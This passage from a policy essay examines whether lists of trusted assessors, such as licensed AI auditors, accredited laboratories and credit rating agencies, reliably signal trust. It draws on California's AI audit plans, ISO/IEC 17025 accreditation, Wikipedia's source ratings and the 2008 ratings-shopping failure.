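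The agency published those recommendations on November 18, with advice from four outside experts. Under the plan, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would also license verifiers and revoke the licences of any that lost their independence or expertise. It would consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. One stated aim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), is for audits to assess risk accurately and not be "regulatory theater".

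If the legislature agrees to the recommendations, a place on the state's list will become far more important, because a developer, which can now ignore IVOs, would need one to stay in business.

The plan covers only catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. According to CalMatters, its co-authors argue that credentialed auditors for these risks will make it easier to evaluate models for other harms. The administrative work may get easier, because the state will have learned how to vet firms. But a firm's ability to judge whether a model would help with a cyberattack doesn't show that it can judge discharge letters.

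### The argument against lists

The most general argument against lists has three steps:

1. How reliable an assessor is depends on the claim, the configuration, the date and the assessor's incentives.
2. An entry on a list names an assessor and gives one verdict on it.
3. The list therefore gives the same verdict to cases in which the assessor's reliability differs.

Good evidence supports the first step. For example, MiniMax-M3 was much better at noticing qualifications added to a résumé than missing ones. An audit can also go out of date when the vendor updates its software.

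To see how a single verdict can mislead, suppose that a list admits any assessor that is right at least 85% of the time. Assessor A is right about 95% of claims that a system can do something and 60% of claims that it is safe. It handles four capability claims for every safety claim, so its overall accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 88\%.$$

Assessor B is right about 84% of both kinds.

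| Assessor | Capability claims | Safety claims | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 88% | Listed |
| B | 84% | 84% | 84% | Not listed |

A buyer who follows the list on a safety question will choose A, which is wrong on two in five safety claims, instead of B, which is wrong on about one in six. Safety claims are only a fifth of A's work but account for two thirds of its mistakes. A's overall score also depends on its mix of work. With equal numbers of each kind of claim, A would score 77.5% and fall below the list's threshold. A could also raise its score by turning down safety work, without becoming more accurate on any kind of claim.

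A single entry for an assessor on a list of trusted sources is misleading only if the assessor's accuracy differs between kinds of claim by enough to affect a decision. If an assessor were right about 95% of capability claims and 92% of safety claims, one entry for both would do little harm. Nobody can therefore know whether a single entry is misleading until the assessor's accuracy has been measured on each kind of claim.

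Some lists also give more than one verdict per entry. The obvious remedy for Assessor A is to list it for capability claims only, and some well-established lists already work this way.

### Lists that carry conditions

Testing laboratories worldwide seek accreditation under the standard ISO/IEC 17025. Accreditation bodies, such as Britain's UKAS, publish a schedule for each laboratory listing the materials it may test, the properties it may measure and the methods it may use. A laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water by one method can't claim that accreditation when it measures lead in paint. Where suitable schemes exist, laboratories also test samples whose correct values the scheme's organisers know, so an entry in the schedule can reflect measured skill as well as documentation.

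The standard handles other differences through the laboratory's report, much as AB 1405 does. The report must state that its results apply only to the items tested. If the customer supplied the sample, the laboratory must add that the results apply to the sample as received. If the hospital's outside auditors had followed this rule, their report would have stated plainly that their finding applied to 200 drafts the vendor had supplied.

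This works well for lead because chemists agree on what lead is and how to measure it. A laboratory could probably get accreditation for something like "detecting omitted medicine changes in English discharge letters" if pharmacists agreed on what counts as an omission and somebody prepared letters with known errors. A schedule for "AI safety" would be much harder to write because there is no agreed method to name. A scheme that listed laboratories for AI safety anyway would again be giving one verdict on a broad and varied group of claims.

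Wikipedia's editors maintain a similar list of several hundred news and reference sources whose reliability they have discussed repeatedly. The grades run from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which means that editors should normally not cite the source. Many entries have conditions. For example, editors rate *Rolling Stone* generally reliable on culture but generally unreliable for coverage of politics and society published since 2011.

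Editors rated the technology site CNET separately for three periods. They considered it generally reliable until October 2020, when a marketing company bought it. They reached no consensus on the next two years, and rated it generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing articles written by AI. The dates therefore reflect changes in both the source's incentives and how it produced its work. Editors also mark an entry as stale if nobody has discussed the source for four years.

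These examples considerably weaken the argument against lists. A list can distinguish between subjects, methods, dates and owners if its maintainers make the effort. But a Wikipedia editor still has to read a cited article to check whether it supports the sentence citing it, and a laboratory's customer still has to know whether lead is the right thing to measure.

### How many conditions a list can hold

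A condition is easy to apply when a reader can check it without first working out how good the report is. Examples are "less than a year old", "tested on English letters" and "not paid for by the vendor". "Tested in a configuration similar to yours" is harder to apply, because most of the effort goes into deciding what counts as similar. The EU's AI Act has the same problem where it allows a deployer to use a provider's impact assessment "in similar cases". A list can include such a phrase, but everyone who uses the list will still have to decide what counts as similar, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

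Conditions also need evidence. Suppose the maintainers of a list want separate entries for four kinds of claim, three kinds of product and two payment arrangements, and renew them every year. That makes 24 entries for each assessor. To show with 95% confidence that an assessor is right more than 85% of the time, they would need at least 19 cases with known answers, and the assessor would have to get all of them right:

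$$0.85^{19} \approx 0.046.$$

They would need 456 cases per assessor every year. Even an assessor that is right 95% of the time would get all 19 cases right only about 38% of the time, so fair tests would need even more cases.

No firm that audits whole companies could supply 456 cases, since a single audit can take months. The list's maintainers would have to leave most entries blank or fill them by assuming that an auditor who is good at one thing is good at another, which would merge the cases again. A list of such auditors can probably support only a few conditions.

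An LLM judge can mark 456 drafts in an afternoon. Preparing the right answers takes most of the work, but the same drafts can test every judge on the market. Detailed lists may therefore be more practical for AI assessors than for human ones, provided that each entry names the judge's exact version and instructions and that the test drafts stay secret.

If enough conditions are added to a list of trusted sources, each entry applies only to one assessor's report on one configuration at one date. The list could still be a useful record of what other buyers concluded, but people can no longer use it to decide whom to trust, because they have to judge each new report separately.

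### What happened when regulators relied on credit ratings

The argument so far depends on assessors behaving the same way whether or not they are on a list. The history of credit ratings is a good reason to doubt that they do. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and AAA is the highest grade. American regulators began to restrict banks' holdings of poorly rated bonds in the 1930s. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) started recognising particular agencies and used their ratings to help decide how much capital brokers had to hold. Many later rules referred to the same agencies.

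This made a high rating valuable even when it contained no information. A fund allowed to buy only highly rated bonds needed the rating, whatever its managers thought of the bond. The bond's seller paid for the rating and could choose the agency.

Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how, before the 2008 crisis, banks packaged loans together and asked an agency to certify the package as AAA. If the agency's staff thought the package didn't deserve that rating, the bank went to a more compliant agency. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Shopping for ratings was not the only cause, since the agencies had also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once.

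Vendors can undermine a list by shopping among its assessors, even if every assessor is honest, just as they can inflate a score by repeating a test. Suppose a list has five assessors, each as strict as the hospital's harder test, with independent errors. If the vendor can visit all five and publish only a pass, a bad product will get at least one pass about 41% of the time. A published pass then raises the hospital's confidence in the product from 80% to only about 91%, compared with 97% if the hospital had picked one assessor at random. Shopping would be less effective if the assessors' errors overlapped, but more effective if assessors learned what vendors want.

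In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. A 2012 rule from the Comptroller of the Currency, for example, requires a national bank to determine for itself that a bond's issuer can meet its commitments. The bank may still consult a rating but can't rely on it alone. These changes reduced official reliance on ratings but shifted the work of assessing credit to banks, including small ones with few analysts.

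Congress did much less about ratings shopping, and issuers still pay for most ratings. It asked the SEC to study a system for assigning agencies to certain securities. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never adopted such a system. California's recommendations take nearly the opposite approach. They would increase official reliance by making audits compulsory, but would also have the state consider assigning the auditors. If legislators required audits without assigning the auditors, they would recreate much of the system that failed in 2008.

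The same concern applies to the early drafts of SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from lawsuits. That protection would have made a certificate worth buying even for a developer that learned nothing from the audit. Legislators later made an audit relevant but not conclusive, which gave developers less reason to look for an easy one.

### Scholl and Freedman on licensed verifiers

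Scholl was replying to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers for AI. In Scholl's summary, Fathom wants the government to define the outcomes that safe AI must achieve and to license IVOs to check for them. Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection from liability. An IVO that failed to ensure those outcomes could lose its licence. Freedman argued that this system would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics.

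Scholl doubts that anyone can insulate facts in this way, and points out that the evidence for vaccine safety hasn't kept vaccines out of politics. That is true, but a government laboratory would have the same problem. The vaccine example is a reason to expect arguments about AI testing under any system, so it gives us little reason to prefer one system to another.

Scholl's argument about incentives is more serious. An IVO that tests more thoroughly than the rules require will be slower and more expensive, so developers will go elsewhere. The penalty for being lax may come years later and be too small to matter. He notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Removal from a list isn't much of a threat if the list has only three or four names and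 the industry can't operate without them.

Customers often correct this problem in other markets. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspection because a fire could harm them. But Scholl expects some AI buyers to prefer lenient verifiers, since much of the harm could fall on other people.

How far this applies depends on the harm. If a drafting system leaves out medicines, its customers can find out within weeks by checking letters, and a hospital has strong reasons to care. An auditor that had approved the system would soon look foolish. For the catastrophic risks in California's plan, a lax auditor might look as good as a strict one for years, and most of the potential victims would not be customers. Scholl's objection is therefore strongest for the risks the state wants to address first.

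A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies, according to CalMatters. Assigning auditors to companies would relieve that pressure, but Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to make IVOs innovate.

That doesn't have to follow, because the state could let IVOs compete for assignments by showing that they find faults. It could give every IVO the same few systems with planted faults and send more work to those that found the most. Testing laboratories already accept similar checks. Somebody would have to build realistic test systems, and IVOs might put in extra effort if they recognised a test. Still, this approach would reward IVOs for skill instead of for pleasing developers.

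Making audits compulsory has another drawback. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who wrote AB 1405, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing that is just for show. Both may be right, since a mandate would force careless developers to do some testing but might lead careful ones to treat the legal minimum as enough.

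### Why people may still need lists

A list of trusted sources has several advantages, and it only has to be better than what people would do without one. Critics often compare lists with a careful expert who weighs every report on its merits, but the hospital's purchasing office has no such expert and asked a chatbot instead.

A shared list of trusted sources saves time. If 200 hospitals each spend 40 hours vetting the same auditor, they use 8,000 hours in total. A single organisation could spend 400 hours vetting the auditor for all of them, which is ten times as thorough and takes a twentieth of the total time. Without the list, a small clinic would probably skip the vetting.

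A list also helps a vendor predict, before paying for an audit, whether buyers will accept it. If each hospital decides afterwards by its own unstated standards, the vendor may conclude that a good audit isn't worth the money. Published criteria also show auditors what they need to improve.

Published decisions are easier to challenge than private ones. Under AB 1405, anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency must give the auditor written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem before removing it from the register. An auditor that a purchasing manager privately distrusts gets no such chance and may never learn why it lost the work. Wikipedia's editors debate the entries on their source list in public, so a newcomer can read the reasons and reopen the discussion.

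Excluding bad assessors can make a favourable audit much more informative. Suppose one auditor in the market passes 70% of bad products, while the others pass 10%, and all of them pass 95% of good ones. If vendors with bad products know which auditor is lenient, they will hire it. A favourable audit from an unknown firm could then raise the hospital's confidence no more than the vendor's own summary did, from 80% to 84%. With the lenient auditor off the list, and each vendor limited to one attempt, a favourable audit would raise it to 97%. California's register won't exclude the lenient auditor by itself, because an auditor can file all its paperwork and still pass most bad products.

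Perhaps the best argument for lists is that they restrain the people who use them. A manager who has promised the wards new software by January will tend to find favourable documents convincing, and judging each source on its merits leaves a lot of room for that bias. If the hospital adopted a list before the purchase, the manager can still depart from it but has to explain why. Wikipedia's list has a similar use, since an editor who likes a claim may be too generous to its source.

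A list also limits good judgement. A new firm with an excellent method may have to wait years for approval, and established firms have an interest in making the criteria hard for newcomers to meet. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, which should help a little.

The evidence usually supports excluding an assessor better than approving one. If Assessor A got only 12 of 20 safety claims right, its true accuracy on such claims is probably between 36% and 81%, and even the top of that range is below the 85% bar. Twenty cases are enough to remove A from the list for safety claims, but showing that another assessor belongs there would take many more, with further cases needed for each additional kind of claim.

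The hospital could therefore refuse to count reports from unlisted sources in favour of a purchase, and treat a listing as a reason to read the source's report. It would then remove the chatbot's review from the file. It might keep the outside audit, but would still have to read what the audit covered. It could still follow up any specific faults that an unlisted source mentioned.
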